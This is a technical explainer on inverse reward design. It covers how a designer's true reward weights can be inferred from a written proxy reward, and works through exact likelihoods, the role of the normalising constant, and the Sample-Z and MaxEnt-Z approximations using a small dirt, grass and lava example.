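# Inferring the True Reward Weights from a Proxy Reward: Approximate Likelihoods in Inverse Reward Design

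## Inferring an intended reward from a written one

Inverse reward design (IRD) is a statistical method that uses the reward function written for an artificial agent to estimate what its designer wanted. A reward function assigns a number to each thing the agent might do, and the agent tries to maximize the total. Designers tend to leave things out, so IRD treats the written function, the proxy reward, as evidence about the true reward, the unobserved function that the designer intended. It outputs a probability for each candidate true reward.

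*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) introduces the method with a story about an engineer, Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target. She expects it to meet dirt paths and grass lawns, so she writes a reward that favours dirt over grass. This reward works in every world she has in mind, but it contains no penalty for lava. When the robot later meets lava, it may drive straight through if it optimises her reward literally. Alice never tested the robot near lava, and a reward with a heavy lava penalty would have produced the same behaviour in her tests, so the missing penalty is no evidence that she is indifferent to lava.

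Oversights are only one reason a written reward differs from the intended one. People who write rewards by hand often reward the means to a goal as well as the goal itself, because an agent learns faster from frequent rewards than from a single reward at the end (*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, 2025).

### Rewards as weighted feature counts

The standard model of step-by-step decisions is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, a reward function, and a horizon, which is the number of steps before the process ends. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and a trajectory, written ξ, is one complete run through the process. An MDP without its reward function describes what can happen but doesn't rank the outcomes. The designer writes her proxy reward for one such MDP,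 the training environment M̃.

IRD in its original form assumes linear rewards. Each trajectory has a vector of feature counts φ(ξ), which records how much of each reward-relevant thing it contains (steps on dirt, say, or steps on grass), and the reward is the weighted sum

r(ξ; w) = w·φ(ξ).

The weights fully specify the designer's preferences. We write w̃ for the weights of the proxy she wrote, w* for those of the true reward, and w for those of any candidate whose probability we want to compute.

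Because the reward is linear in the weights, they can be taken outside the expectation, and the expected reward of an agent that behaves randomly is w·E[φ(ξ)]. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) gives this derivation. The average feature counts of a behaviour are therefore enough to compute its expected reward under any candidate weights, and two behaviours with the same averages have the same expected reward whatever w* is.

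Two trajectories are enough to show the whole calculation. In this example, the features are (dirt, grass, lava). The training environment has path A, with counts (1, 0, 0), and path B, with counts (0, 1, 0). Neither path touches lava.

### Inferring rewards from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the older problem of inferring a reward from behaviour. Ng and Russell set it out in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), taking observed, optimal behaviour as the data. They named degeneracy as the key difficulty, meaning that a large set of reward functions makes the same behaviour optimal. That set always includes weights of zero, which make every action equally good. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), Abbeel and Ng accepted that they might never recover the expert's reward and aimed to match the expert's performance instead.

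Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with the ambiguity by choosing among probability distributions over trajectories. Many such distributions reproduce the demonstrator's average feature counts. The principle of maximum entropy picks the one that shows no further preference beyond that match. In a world without chance it has the form

P(ξ | w) = exp(w·φ(ξ)) / Σ exp(w·φ(ξ′)),

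where the sum runs over all trajectories ξ′. Trajectories with equal reward are equally probable, and each extra unit of reward multiplies the probability by e, about 2.718. In the two-path world, an agent with weights (1, −1, 0) scores path A at 1 and path B at −1. It takes A with probability e/(e + 1/e) = 0.881.

The formula has some support as a description of people who choose sensibly but imperfectly. Ziebart and colleagues fitted it to GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and tested it on 7,403 held-out trips. On average, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took. The figure was 72.4% for a model that always picks the fastest route and 77.7% for the best rival IRL model, so the advantage over other IRL models was small, though statistically significant.

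Worlds with randomness are harder to handle, and the tractable formula that Ziebart and colleagues give for them assumes that this randomness has little effect on behaviour. Gleave and Toyer explain that when it does matter, maximising entropy over whole trajectories favours actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes, because randomness in the environment counts towards the entropy. Maximum causal entropy, a later version, counts only the randomness in the agent's own choices. The two versions agree in deterministic worlds such as the two-path one.

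### The designer's problem and its inverse

Unlike IRL, which infers rewards from behaviour, IRD infers them from a written reward, so it needs an account of how designers arrive at the rewards they write. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues base theirs on *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009). Singh and colleagues start from an agent, a distribution of environments and a fitness function that scores the agent's whole history. They define the optimal reward function as the one that gives the agent the highest expected fitness. This reward function need not resemble the fitness function.

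In one simulation by Singh and colleagues, an agent lived on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Fitness rose by one for every step on which the agent was not hungry. Thirst had no direct effect on fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. They searched 3,240 reward functions, and the best one penalized hunger and thirst together (−0.05) more than hunger alone (−0.01). Every function that beat the best purely fitness-based reward included some penalty for thirst. A competent designer may thus put weight on something she does not value for its own sake, which is one more reason not to read a reward function as a statement of what its author wants.

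In that work the agent is the limited party: it learns slowly, and a well-chosen reward compensates. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the designer the limited party. Their reward design problem has four components:

- the true reward;
- the training environment M̃;
- the set of proxies that the designer could write;
- an agent model π(ξ | w̃, M̃), which gives the probability of each trajectory when the agent receives the proxy w̃ in M̃.

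The designer's task is to find a proxy under which this agent earns high true reward. The inverse problem is to recover the true reward weights w* from the proxy she chose, given the training environment, the set of proxies she could have written, the agent model and a space of possible true rewards.

IRD infers the true reward from the proxy and the training environment by assuming that a proxy is more likely the more true reward it leads to in that environment. The restriction to the training environment is important. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), which models agents that optimise an approximate reward, omits this restriction and treats the proxy as independent of the agent's environment given the true reward. IRD is compatible with this in one respect, since Alice knows nothing about the world in which her robot will end up. But IRD also gives the robot a record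 of the world she had in mind, which it can use to work out which parts of her reward she had any reason to get right.

### The exact likelihood

To turn the assumption into a formula, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues take the maximum-entropy distribution as their agent model, so that π(ξ | w̃, M̃) is proportional to exp(w̃·φ(ξ)). (The published formula has w where w̃ belongs, but the distribution is conditional on the proxy and makes sense only with the proxy's weights.) Averaging the feature counts over this distribution gives the averaged features

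φ̃ = E[φ(ξ)], with ξ drawn from π(ξ | w̃, M̃).

They describe the behaviour that the proxy produces in training. If the true weights are w, this behaviour has an expected true reward of w·φ̃. A perfect designer would choose the proxy for which that number is highest. A fallible one, in the model, chooses each proxy with a probability that grows exponentially with it:

P(w̃ | w, M̃) = exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w).

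The rationality parameter β sets how close to optimal the designer is. At β = 0 she picks a proxy at random, and as β grows she settles on the best one. The normalising constant Z(w) adds up the same exponential over every proxy v that she could have written, each with its own averaged features φ̃(v):

Z(w) = ∫ exp(β w·φ̃(v)) dv,

or a sum, if the set is finite.

The exponential rule therefore appears at two levels, once for the agent choosing a trajectory by the proxy reward and once for the designer choosing a proxy by the true reward. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats the designer's choice as one case of a wider family, in which comparisons, demonstrations, corrections and written rewards are all choices from a set of options. The probability of choosing an option is the exponentiated reward of the behaviour it stands for, divided by the sum of the exponentiated rewards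 for all the options. For a written reward, the options are proxies, and each proxy stands for the behaviour it produces.

Suppose Alice can choose among three proxies in the two-path world: a = (1, −1, 0), which rewards dirt and penalizes grass; b = (−1, 1, 0), which does the reverse; and c = (0, 0, 0), which gives both zero weight. She writes a. With β = 1, the agent takes path A with probability 0.881, so the feature averages are φ̃ = (0.881, 0.119, 0). If she had written b, the averages would have been (0.119, 0.881, 0). Under c, the agent would have taken each path with probability 0.5, giving (0.5, 0.5, 0).

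If the true weights are also a, the behaviour under proxy a is worth 0.881 − 0.119 = 0.762, the behaviour under b is worth −0.762, and the behaviour under c is worth 0. The exponentials of these values are 2.142, 0.467 and 1, which add up to Z(a) = 3.609. The probability that Alice writes a is therefore 2.142/3.609 = 0.593. Repeating this calculation for each possible set of true weights fills in a table.

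| True weights | Alice writes a | Alice writes b | Alice writes c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = (1, −1, 0) | 0.593 | 0.129 | 0.277 |
| b = (−1, 1, 0) | 0.129 | 0.593 | 0.277 |
| c = (0, 0, 0) | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

In the column for the proxy she wrote, the likelihoods are 0.593 for a, 0.333 for c and 0.129 for b. The preferences are weak because a designer with β = 1 and so little at stake often makes mistakes. At β = 5, the likelihood of a rises to 0.978 and that of b drops below 0.001. The likelihood of c stays at one third for any β, since a designer who does not care which path the robot takes has no reason to prefer one proxy over another.

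The definition of IRD does not require a maximum-entropy agent. A conference referee asked whether one could do without it, and one can. With an agent that always takes the best path and splits evenly when there is a tie, the averaged features under a become (1, 0, 0) and the likelihood of a at β = 1 rises to 0.665. The rest of the calculation is the same.

### Why Z(w) has to stay

Ranking candidates by exp(β w·φ̃) alone, without dividing by Z(w), would introduce a modest error in the table's example. The ratio of a to c would be 2.142 instead of the correct 1.780, because Z(a) is 3.609 and Z(c) is 3.

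The candidate (11, 9, 0), which is a with ten extra points for each kind of terrain, shows the problem more clearly. Both training paths gain ten points, so a designer with these preferences has the same reasons for choosing among proxies as one with preferences a. Yet the unnormalised score is e¹⁰ times higher, a factor of about 22,000. A robot that ranked candidates by this score would conclude that Alice almost certainly loves all terrain, and adding further points would raise the score without limit. Dividing by Z(w) removes the problem, because the factor e¹⁰ appears in the numerator and in every term of Z(w), so it cancels and the likelihood is again 0.593.

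Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe this as calibration. The constant measures how good the behaviour under all the available proxies would be if w were the true weights, so a candidate does not become more probable merely because all of that behaviour has high reward under it. They also prove the matching result for features. If one adds a fixed vector φ₀ to the feature counts of every trajectory, the agent's behaviour does not change, and the numerator and denominator are both multiplied by exp(β w·φ₀), so the posterior does not change either. The zero point of a feature is usually arbitrary, so an inference that depended on it would be hard to defend.

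### Two constants, one of them harmless

Bayes' rule turns the likelihood into a posterior:

P(w | w̃, M̃) = P(w̃ | w, M̃) P(w) / P(w̃ | M̃).

The denominator of Bayes' rule is also a normalising constant, and it is easy to confuse with Z(w). Z(w) integrates over the proxies that Alice might have written, with the truth fixed at w, while the denominator integrates over the possible truths, with the proxy fixed at the one she wrote. The reviews of *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), which NIPS (now NeurIPS) put online, contain an example of this confusion. The submitted paper described the constant as an integral over possible proxies. The second referee objected that the integral runs over w* and worried about "substantial confusion here at the core idea of the whole paper", but revised the score after the section was clarified.

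Dividing by Z(w) makes each row of the table sum to one. The columns need not sum to one, and the first sums to 1.056. If the three candidates have equal prior probability, dividing the first column by 1.056 gives the posterior, which is 0.562 for a, 0.316 for c and 0.123 for b.

The difference decides which integral one has to compute. Posteriors over many weights are usually out of reach directly, and statisticians draw samples from them with Markov chain Monte Carlo. The common Metropolis–Hastings version moves from one candidate w to another, w′, with a probability that depends on the ratio of their posteriors. With a symmetric rule for proposing moves the ratio is

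[exp(β w′·φ̃) P(w′) / exp(β w·φ̃) P(w)] × [Z(w) / Z(w′)].

P(w̃ | M̃) has dropped out because it is the same for every candidate, but the ratio of the two Zs remains. *MCMC for doubly-intractable distributions* (Murray, Ghahramani and MacKay, 2006; posted online in 2012) called posteriors with this property "doubly intractable" because sampling is already approximate unless it runs forever, and each step also requires an infeasible computation. *On Russian Roulette Estimates for Bayesian Inference with Doubly-Intractable Likelihoods* (2013) likewise distinguishes the intractable denominator in Bayes' rule, which is common and generally harmless, from the constant that varies with the parameters, which causes the difficulty.

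The normalizing constant Z(w) is especially hard to compute in IRD. With three proxies it was a short sum, but real weights are continuous, so Z(w) is an integral over infinitely many proxies. Evaluating the integrand at each one requires solving a planning problem to find how the agent would behave. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore approximate the constant, either with a finite sample of other rewards or with the constant from maximum-entropy IRL.

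Z(w) also makes the inference depend on what else Alice could have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this with how people understand speech. A listener who hears that some of the apples are red usually infers that some are not, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. Suppose that Alice could also have written (1, −1, −10), which produces the same behaviour in training as a. If a is the truth, the two proxies are equally good, so the probability that she writes a falls from 0.593 to 0.372. With the same equal prior over a, b and c, the posterior for a falls from 0.562 to 0.505, even though her preferences and the proxy she wrote are unchanged. The data do not settle which proxies belong in the set, so whoever applies IRD has to decide.

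### Features that training never varied

With the original three proxies, another candidate for the true reward is d = (1, −1, −10), which agrees with a on dirt and grass but penalises lava heavily. The averaged features are (0.881, 0.119, 0), so the lava weight is multiplied by zero and d scores 0.762, the same as a. Every term of Z(d) also equals the corresponding term of Z(a), because no proxy can send the agent over lava in a world that has none. The likelihood is therefore 0.593 for both a and d, and the zero weight on lava in Alice's proxy is no evidence about which of them she means.

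More generally, suppose that feature j has the same count k on every trajectory in the training environment, with k = 0 when the feature is absent. Then the averaged features for any proxy v the designer considers contain k in position j, so the weight w_j contributes the factor exp(β w_j k) to the numerator and to every term of Z(w). This factor cancels, so the likelihood does not depend on w_j and the posterior for that weight equals its prior.

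More precisely, the proxy doesn't change the distribution of w_j given the other weights. If the prior treats lava and grass as independent, beliefs about lava stay the same. If it links them, perhaps because people who dislike one kind of rough ground tend to dislike others, evidence about grass also changes beliefs about lava, but only through the prior.

Combinations of features can be flat in the same way. Every path in the example has one unit of terrain in total, so adding equal amounts to the dirt and grass weights changes nothing, as we saw with (11, 9, 0). The robot can therefore learn the difference between the two weights from training, but not their common level. How much of the true reward such gaps leave undetermined is a general question of identifiability.

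Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write, more loosely, that two rewards with similar behaviour in training should count as equally likely. Under the formula, similar behaviour is not enough. An agent that always takes the best path would choose A under both a and (10, −10, 0), but the likelihoods are 0.593 and 0.9995, because a designer with ten times as much at stake would hardly ever write the wrong proxy. The likelihood depends on β and w only through their product, so larger weights have the same effect as a more careful designer. Two candidates always have equal likelihoods when their rewards differ by the same constant on every training trajectory, as those of a and d do.

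The choice of prior matters fairly little for dirt and grass, since the proxy pulls the posterior towards a from most starting points, but it determines what the robot believes about lava. A robot that starts with equal probability on a and d still has equal probability on them after reading Alice's reward. If it maximises expected reward, it will act as though lava had a weight of −5, the average of the two. If the prior were centred on zero, the same robot would be indifferent to lava on average, however uncertain it was. To avoid lava, it would also have to plan cautiously, giving extra weight to the bad possibilities.

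## Estimating the likelihood by sampling other rewards

One way to approximate Z(w) is to plan for a limited number of proxies and add up the results. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this Sample-Z.

### The algorithm

Sample-Z needs the proxy w̃, the training environment M̃, a number N and a distribution from which to draw weights.

1. Plan in M̃ with the proxy w̃ and record the averaged features φ̃.
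2. Draw N sets of weights, w_1 to w_N.
3. Plan in M̃ with each w_i and store the feature counts φ_i of the resulting behaviour.
4. For each candidate w, plan in M̃ with w itself and record its feature counts φ_w.
5. Estimate the constant for that candidate as Ẑ(w) = exp(β w·φ_w) + Σ exp(β w·φ_i), where the sum runs over the N stored behaviours.
6. Give the candidate the score exp(β w·φ̃) P(w) / Ẑ(w).

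Each sampled w_i is a set of reward weights Alice might have written, and the candidate w is a set she might have wanted. The stored counts φ_i describe what the robot would have done if she had written w_i, so they don't depend on w. The candidate enters only through the product w·φ_i, which is the value of that behaviour if her true weights are w. The same stored counts can therefore be reused for every candidate.

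Sample-Z sums the sampled terms, whereas the standard estimate of an integral would average them and multiply by the volume of the region they came from. The missing factor is the same for every candidate, so omitting it doesn't change the ratios between scores, and the posterior depends only on those ratios.

### What it costs

Step 1 takes one planning run and step 3 takes N. After that, using the pool for each new candidate takes only N dot products between the candidate's weights and the stored counts. Finding the candidate's own behaviour φ_w still takes a new planning run if that candidate has not come up before.

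Suppose the pool has 1,000 rewards and a Markov chain visits 10,000 distinct candidates. Sample-Z then requires 11,001 planning runs, 10,000 of them for the candidates' own terms. Without those terms, it would require 1,001. Drawing a fresh pool for every candidate would require about ten million runs.

Considering only candidates that are already in the pool avoids the extra runs. Their behaviour has already been computed, so N + 1 runs are enough in total. However, the posterior is then over N points instead of a continuous space, and with many features those points cover the space thinly.

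The first referee asked Hadfield-Menell and colleagues to discuss the complexity of their approximations. The published paper doesn't quantify the computation required, but it identifies planning as a bottleneck during inference and suggests using agent models that plan only approximately. The amount of computation also grows with the number of training environments, because behaviour stored for one environment can't be reused in another. This matters for *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018), which lets the designer write a separate reward for each environment.

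### Why the candidate belongs in its own sum

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues justify the extra term in one sentence: they "found empirically that it helped". The two-path example suggests why.

Alice wrote a = (1, −1, 0), and her other options were b = (−1, 1, 0) and c = (0, 0, 0). Suppose β = 1 and the pool contains only b and c. For candidate a, the stored behaviours contribute 0.467 and 1, so the estimated constant is 1.467 instead of the correct 3.609. The numerator is still 2.142, so the estimated likelihood is 1.46, which is impossible for a probability.

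The error matters because it is not the same for all the likelihoods. For candidate b, the pool contains b itself, the proxy that performs best when b is the true reward, so the normalizing constant is only slightly too low and the likelihood rises from 0.129 to 0.149. The ratio of a's likelihood to b's rises from 4.6 to 9.8. Adding each candidate to its own sum gives the figures in the last column.

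| Candidate | Exact likelihood | Pool of b and c only | Pool plus the candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.593 | 1.460 | 0.593 |
| b | 0.129 | 0.149 | 0.088 |
| c | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.333 |
| Posterior for a, equal priors | 0.562 | 0.692 | 0.585 |

The repair is exact for a, because the candidate was the only proxy missing from the pool. It overshoots for b, because b now counts twice. The ratio of a to b is still too high, at 6.7, but the posterior for a is much closer to the right answer.

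Leaving out the term causes a larger error when the designer is more careful. At β = 5, the term for the behaviour under a is exp(3.81), or about 45, for a designer who wants a. A pool of b and c then gives a an estimated likelihood of 44, and the ratio of a to b is about 91,000 instead of 2,030. Including the candidates' own terms brings the ratio to about 4,000, which is still about twice the correct value.

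It seems likely that the term helps for this reason in larger problems too. Z(w) depends most on the behaviour that is best under w, and a pool of random rewards can easily miss that behaviour. The one reward certain to produce good behaviour under w is w itself. If the agent optimises exactly, no behaviour scores higher under w than φ_w, so Ẑ(w) is always larger than the numerator and the estimated likelihood stays below one. (For a maximum-entropy agent the guarantee is only approximate, since the proxy (10, −10, 0) makes the agent pursue dirt more single-mindedly than a does and so earns more reward by a's own standard.)

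One could also add the proxy that Alice wrote. This would need no extra computation of φ̃, which is already known, and it would make all three likelihoods in the table above exact. But the candidate's own term would still be needed. If β = 5 and the pool contains only c, adding Alice's proxy gives candidate b a likelihood of 0.022, about 45 times too high, because the sum leaves out b's own behaviour, which would have been much better for someone who wanted b. Adding the candidate instead gives the correct value, 0.0005.

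### A misprint in the formula

The candidate's term has appeared in three forms. One version of the paper has w·φ_w, without the exponential and β that the other terms in the sum have. Another has exp(w·φ_w), without β. A later text by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues has the correct form, exp(β w·φ_w).

The same conclusion follows from the invariance to feature shifts. A shift by φ₀ multiplies the numerator and each stored term by exp(β w·φ₀), so it must multiply the candidate's term by the same factor. This holds for exp(β w·φ_w), but it holds for exp(w·φ_w) only when β = 1. It does not hold for w·φ_w, because the shift adds w·φ₀ to that term instead of multiplying it.

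Leaving out the exponential can make the estimated likelihood negative. Suppose that both paths begin with two extra steps on grass, which gives the robot no reason to change its choice. With the exponential form, the likelihood of a is still 0.593. With the bare form, a's own term is 0.762 − 2 = −1.238 and the two stored terms shrink to a total of 0.199. The estimated constant is then negative, and the "probability" that Alice wrote her proxy is −0.28. Anyone who implements Sample-Z from the wrong version of the formula could get this kind of result.

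### Where the estimate goes wrong

If we leave out the candidate's term for now and draw the pool uniformly from the possible proxies, the suitably scaled sum equals Z on average. The estimated likelihood is too high on average because the sum is in its denominator, and underestimating Z raises the likelihood by more than overestimating Z by the same amount lowers it.

In the two-path world with β = 1, we can calculate the bias by listing every possible pool. Each pool contains two proxies drawn at random from Alice's three, allowing repeats, and we multiply the sum by 3/2 to make up for using two proxies instead of three. Averaged over all pools, the likelihood of a is 0.725 instead of 0.593, which is 22% too high. The likelihood of b is too high by the same percentage. The likelihood of c has no error, because someone who is indifferent between the paths assigns the same value to every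 behaviour, so it doesn't matter which ones are in the pool. The bias therefore favours candidates with strong preferences over indifferent ones. It falls roughly in proportion to 1/N, and with 100 draws it is about a third of one per cent.

The estimate becomes less reliable as β grows. If one stored behaviour scores one point higher than another, its term in the sum is e times larger at β = 1 and 148 times larger at β = 5. At large β, a sum over a thousand rewards may therefore depend mostly on two or three of them, which makes the estimate about as reliable as one based on two or three draws. This is a problem because a large β describes a competent designer, whose proxy should be the most informative.

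Including the candidate's own term protects against the worst of this, but it introduces another error. Suppose that only one possible proxy in a thousand produces the behaviour that suits w, and that β is large enough for this behaviour to dominate Z(w). A pool of 100 will probably contain no such proxy. The candidate's term then adds one to the sum, as though such proxies made up about one in a hundred, so the estimated constant is ten times too high and the likelihood ten times too low. Including the term is still better than leaving it out, because the error from leaving it out grows exponentially with β. The error from including it doesn't, and it disappears as N grows.

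### Which rewards to draw

More samples do not help if they come from the wrong distribution. The exact formula gives equal weight to every proxy Alice could have written. If the sampler draws some regions of that set more often than others, and the estimate does not divide each term by its sampling density, the sum converges to the constant for a different designer, one who favors some rewards before considering what they do. That may describe real designers better, but then it should be a deliberate assumption.

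Drawing weights uniformly also requires choosing limits, because the integral over unbounded weights is infinite. In the two-path world, suppose Alice could write any weights between −1 and 1. With β = 1 and an unlimited number of samples, a is about 2.0 times as likely as c. If the limits are −10 and 10, the ratio is about 1.5. Larger weights make the agent choose more consistently, so the wider range contains more proxies that make it very likely to take the dirt path. Alice's choice of a, which leaves the agent on grass 12% of the time, is then weaker evidence that she prefers dirt.

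Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give neither N nor the distribution of the sampled weights. Their paper's second referee quoted a phrase from the submission, "constrained to lie on a hypercube", which suggests that each weight had fixed limits, but the phrase is not in the published text. Anyone repeating the work has to choose both settings, and the example above indicates that the choice of distribution can change the posterior even when sampling error is negligible.

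### One pool for all candidates

The errors in the candidates' constants are related because every candidate uses the same stored behaviours. If two candidates have similar weights, they assign similar values to these behaviours, and the behaviours missing from the pool affect both constants in similar ways. Much of the error therefore cancels when one compares them. Less of it cancels when the weights are far apart, as a and b showed.

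The cancellation is complete for features that did not vary in training. Like the exact formula, Sample-Z gives a and the lava-averse candidate d = (1, −1, −10) the same likelihood, whatever the pool contains. It therefore adds no false evidence about lava, even when its estimate is poor for dirt and grass.

Drawing a fresh pool for every candidate would lose this property. If a's pool were b and c, and d's pool were a and c, the likelihoods of a and d without their own terms would be 1.46 and 0.68. The robot would then conclude, because of an accident of sampling, that Alice probably doesn't mind lava. For IRD's intended purpose, the fixed pool is better, and it also takes less computation.

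When a Markov chain uses one fixed pool of sampled rewards, the errors from that pool never average out. The chain converges to the posterior implied by the pool, and running it longer only estimates the same wrong distribution more precisely. The chain can look stable throughout. A simple check is to repeat the inference with a second, independent pool and see how much the answer changes, which requires another N planning runs. This check won't reveal errors that both pools share, such as those caused by overly narrow limits on the weights.

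### The link to approximate Bayesian computation

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe Sample-Z as "inspired by methods in approximate Bayesian computation" (ABC). Statisticians use ABC when they can simulate a process but can't evaluate its likelihood. In the simplest version, they draw a parameter value from the prior, simulate data with it, and keep the value if the simulated data are close enough to the real data. The values they keep are approximately a sample from the posterior.

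For Alice this would mean drawing a true reward from a, b and c, simulating the proxy that a designer with that reward would write, and keeping only the cases where the simulated designer writes a. With equal priors, the cases kept would be 56% a, 32% c and 12% b, which is the exact posterior. With continuous weights, no simulated proxy would match Alice's exactly, so one would have to accept proxies that are close to hers, perhaps by comparing the behaviour they produce. Each simulated designer would also have to choose among many proxies, and finding the behaviour each proxy produces requires planning runs.

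Like ABC, Sample-Z uses simulations in place of an intractable integral. But it keeps the explicit formula exp(β w·φ̃) for the numerator and does not simulate the designer's choice or reject any candidates, so it is closer to ordinary Monte Carlo integration. In ABC, much of the error comes from how loosely the simulated data have to match the real data, and one can reduce it by requiring a closer match and discarding more simulations. Sample-Z has no such tolerance, so its accuracy depends on N and on which rewards go into the pool.

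## Replacing the proxy with averaged features and imagined demonstrations

MaxEnt-Z, the other approximation by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, does without a pool of sampled rewards. Instead of integrating over the proxies that Alice could have written, it sums over the trajectories that the robot could have taken in the training environment:

P̂(w̃ | w, M̃) = exp(β w·φ̃) / (Σ exp(w·φ(ξ)))^β.

This is the likelihood from maximum-entropy IRL. The robot computes the average feature counts it would produce under Alice's proxy, pretends an expert has given it β demonstrations with those counts, and infers a reward from them. The better it believes Alice is at writing rewards, the more demonstrations it imagines.

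### The algorithm

1. Solve the training environment M̃ with the proxy w̃, using the maximum-entropy agent, and record the averaged features φ̃.
2. For each candidate w, compute L(w) = log Σ exp(w·φ(ξ)), where the sum runs over all trajectories in M̃.
3. Give the candidate the score exp(β[w·φ̃ − L(w)]) P(w).
4. Use the scores in a Markov chain, or divide them by their total if there are only a few candidates.

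Listing every possible action sequence in step 2 is impractical, because a robot with four actions and 20 steps has about 1.1 trillion of them. Soft value iteration, which Gleave and Toyer derive in detail, avoids this. It works backwards from the last step, like ordinary planning, but replaces the value of the best action in each state with the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all the action values. In a deterministic world with a fixed starting state, the value it computes for that state is L(w). On a ten-by-ten grid this takes about 8,000 small updates. In the two-path world it takes one, and for a = (1, −1, 0) the result is log(e + 1/e) = 1.127.

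MaxEnt-Z still requires a planning run for each new candidate. A chain that visits 10,000 candidates needs 10,001 runs, compared with 11,001 for Sample-Z with a pool of 1,000, so MaxEnt-Z saves relatively few runs. Its advantages are that nobody has to choose the size of the pool or the distribution it is sampled from, and that the constant has no sampling error.

The published formula weights all trajectories equally before accounting for reward, which suits deterministic environments. For stochastic environments, Gleave and Toyer show that the expected log-likelihood under maximum causal entropy is the demonstrator's expected reward minus the soft value of the starting state, plus a constant that doesn't depend on the weights. One can therefore keep the algorithm and replace L(w) with that value. Their derivation requires the demonstrations to follow the environment's transition probabilities,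 which a finite set of real demonstrations does only approximately. Imagined demonstrations do so exactly, because φ̃ is a computed expectation.

### Why averages are enough

*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) writes the maximum-entropy log-likelihood as a sum in which each demonstration ξ contributes w·φ(ξ) − L(w). The second term is the same for every demonstration. If m demonstrations have average feature counts φ̄, their total is therefore

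m(w·φ̄ − L(w)).

Setting m = β and φ̄ = φ̃ gives the logarithm of the MaxEnt-Z likelihood. The constant has an exponent because each imagined demonstration contributes its own copy of the sum over trajectories. β need not be a whole number, because the formula can give half a demonstration half the weight, even though half a demonstration makes no sense as data.

When the reward is linear, φ̄ is what statisticians call a sufficient summary, because the individual trajectories contain no further information about the weights. Suppose the training environment had a third path, C, with half a unit of dirt and half a unit of grass. A robot that always takes C has the same averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0), as one that tosses a coin to choose between A and B. Every linear reward gives the two behaviours the same average value, so treating them as identical loses no information about the weights. But if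 Alice's dislike of grass were proportional to the square of the amount, the average penalty would be 0.5 for the coin-tossing robot and only 0.25 for the other. No weights on these features can express that preference, and it can't be inferred from the averages.

With a nonlinear reward, the robot would have to keep the trajectories themselves and average each candidate's reward over them. Gleave and Toyer note that maximum-entropy IRL loses its feature-matching justification in that case, although it still appears to work well in practice.

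The averages also don't determine which proxy Alice wrote. The proxy (1, −1, −10) would give the same averages and the same posterior as a.

### Moving the zero point of a feature

Adding a fixed vector φ₀ to every trajectory's feature counts changes neither the exact posterior nor the MaxEnt-Z posterior. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state this in their Proposition 1 but write out the algebra only for the exact likelihood, though the algebra for MaxEnt-Z is short.

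The shift multiplies exp(w̃·φ(ξ)) by exp(w̃·φ₀) for every trajectory. This factor cancels when the agent's probabilities are normalised, so the agent behaves as before and its averaged features become φ̃ + φ₀. The numerator of the likelihood gains the factor exp(β w·φ₀). Each term in the sum over trajectories gains the factor exp(w·φ₀), so the sum raised to the power β also gains exp(β w·φ₀), and the two factors cancel. Without the exponent on the sum, they would cancel only at β = 1.

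The proof requires every trajectory to receive the same shift. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define their decision processes with a fixed horizon, so adding a constant to a feature at every step adds the same total to every trajectory. Ziebart and colleagues allow paths of different lengths, so the result can fail. Suppose path A has one step of dirt and path B has two steps of grass. Under a, the paths are worth 1 and −2, and the agent takes A with probability 0.953. Adding one to the dirt count at every step raises A's value by one and B's by two. The paths are then worth 2 and 0, and the probability of taking A drops to 0.881, which changes both the robot's behaviour and the evidence it imagines.

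The result also applies only to inference, not to planning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot that plans for the worst case among several candidate rewards is sensitive to the zero point of the features, even if the posterior they are drawn from is not.

### The proxy is always a best fit

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do not analyse the shape of the MaxEnt-Z likelihood, but two derivatives are enough to describe it. Differentiating L(w) gives

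Σ φ(ξ) exp(w·φ(ξ)) / Σ exp(w·φ(ξ)),

which is the average feature count of a maximum-entropy agent with reward weights w. Writing this as E_w[φ], the gradient of the log-likelihood is

β(φ̃ − E_w[φ]).

Ziebart and colleagues give the same gradient, without the factor β, for real demonstrations. In IRD, the averaged features φ̃ come from an agent with the proxy's weights w̃, so when w = w̃, φ̃ equals E_w[φ] and the gradient is zero.

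Differentiating again gives −β Cov_w[φ], where Cov_w[φ] is the covariance of the feature counts across the agent's trajectories. A covariance can't be negative in any direction, so the log-likelihood never curves upwards and any point with zero gradient is a global maximum. (Ziebart and colleagues call the function convex; it is concave, as *Interaction-limited Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) states.)

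Alice's proxy is therefore always among the candidates that fit best. Other candidates tie with it if their rewards differ from the proxy's by a constant on every training trajectory, as those of (1, −1, −10) and (11, 9, 0) do. Ordinary maximum-entropy IRL, which looks for the single best set of weights, would be pointless here because it could only return the proxy or a candidate tied with it. MaxEnt-Z adds the uncertainty around the proxy, including the complete uncertainty about lava. Only the prior can make another candidate more probable than the proxy.

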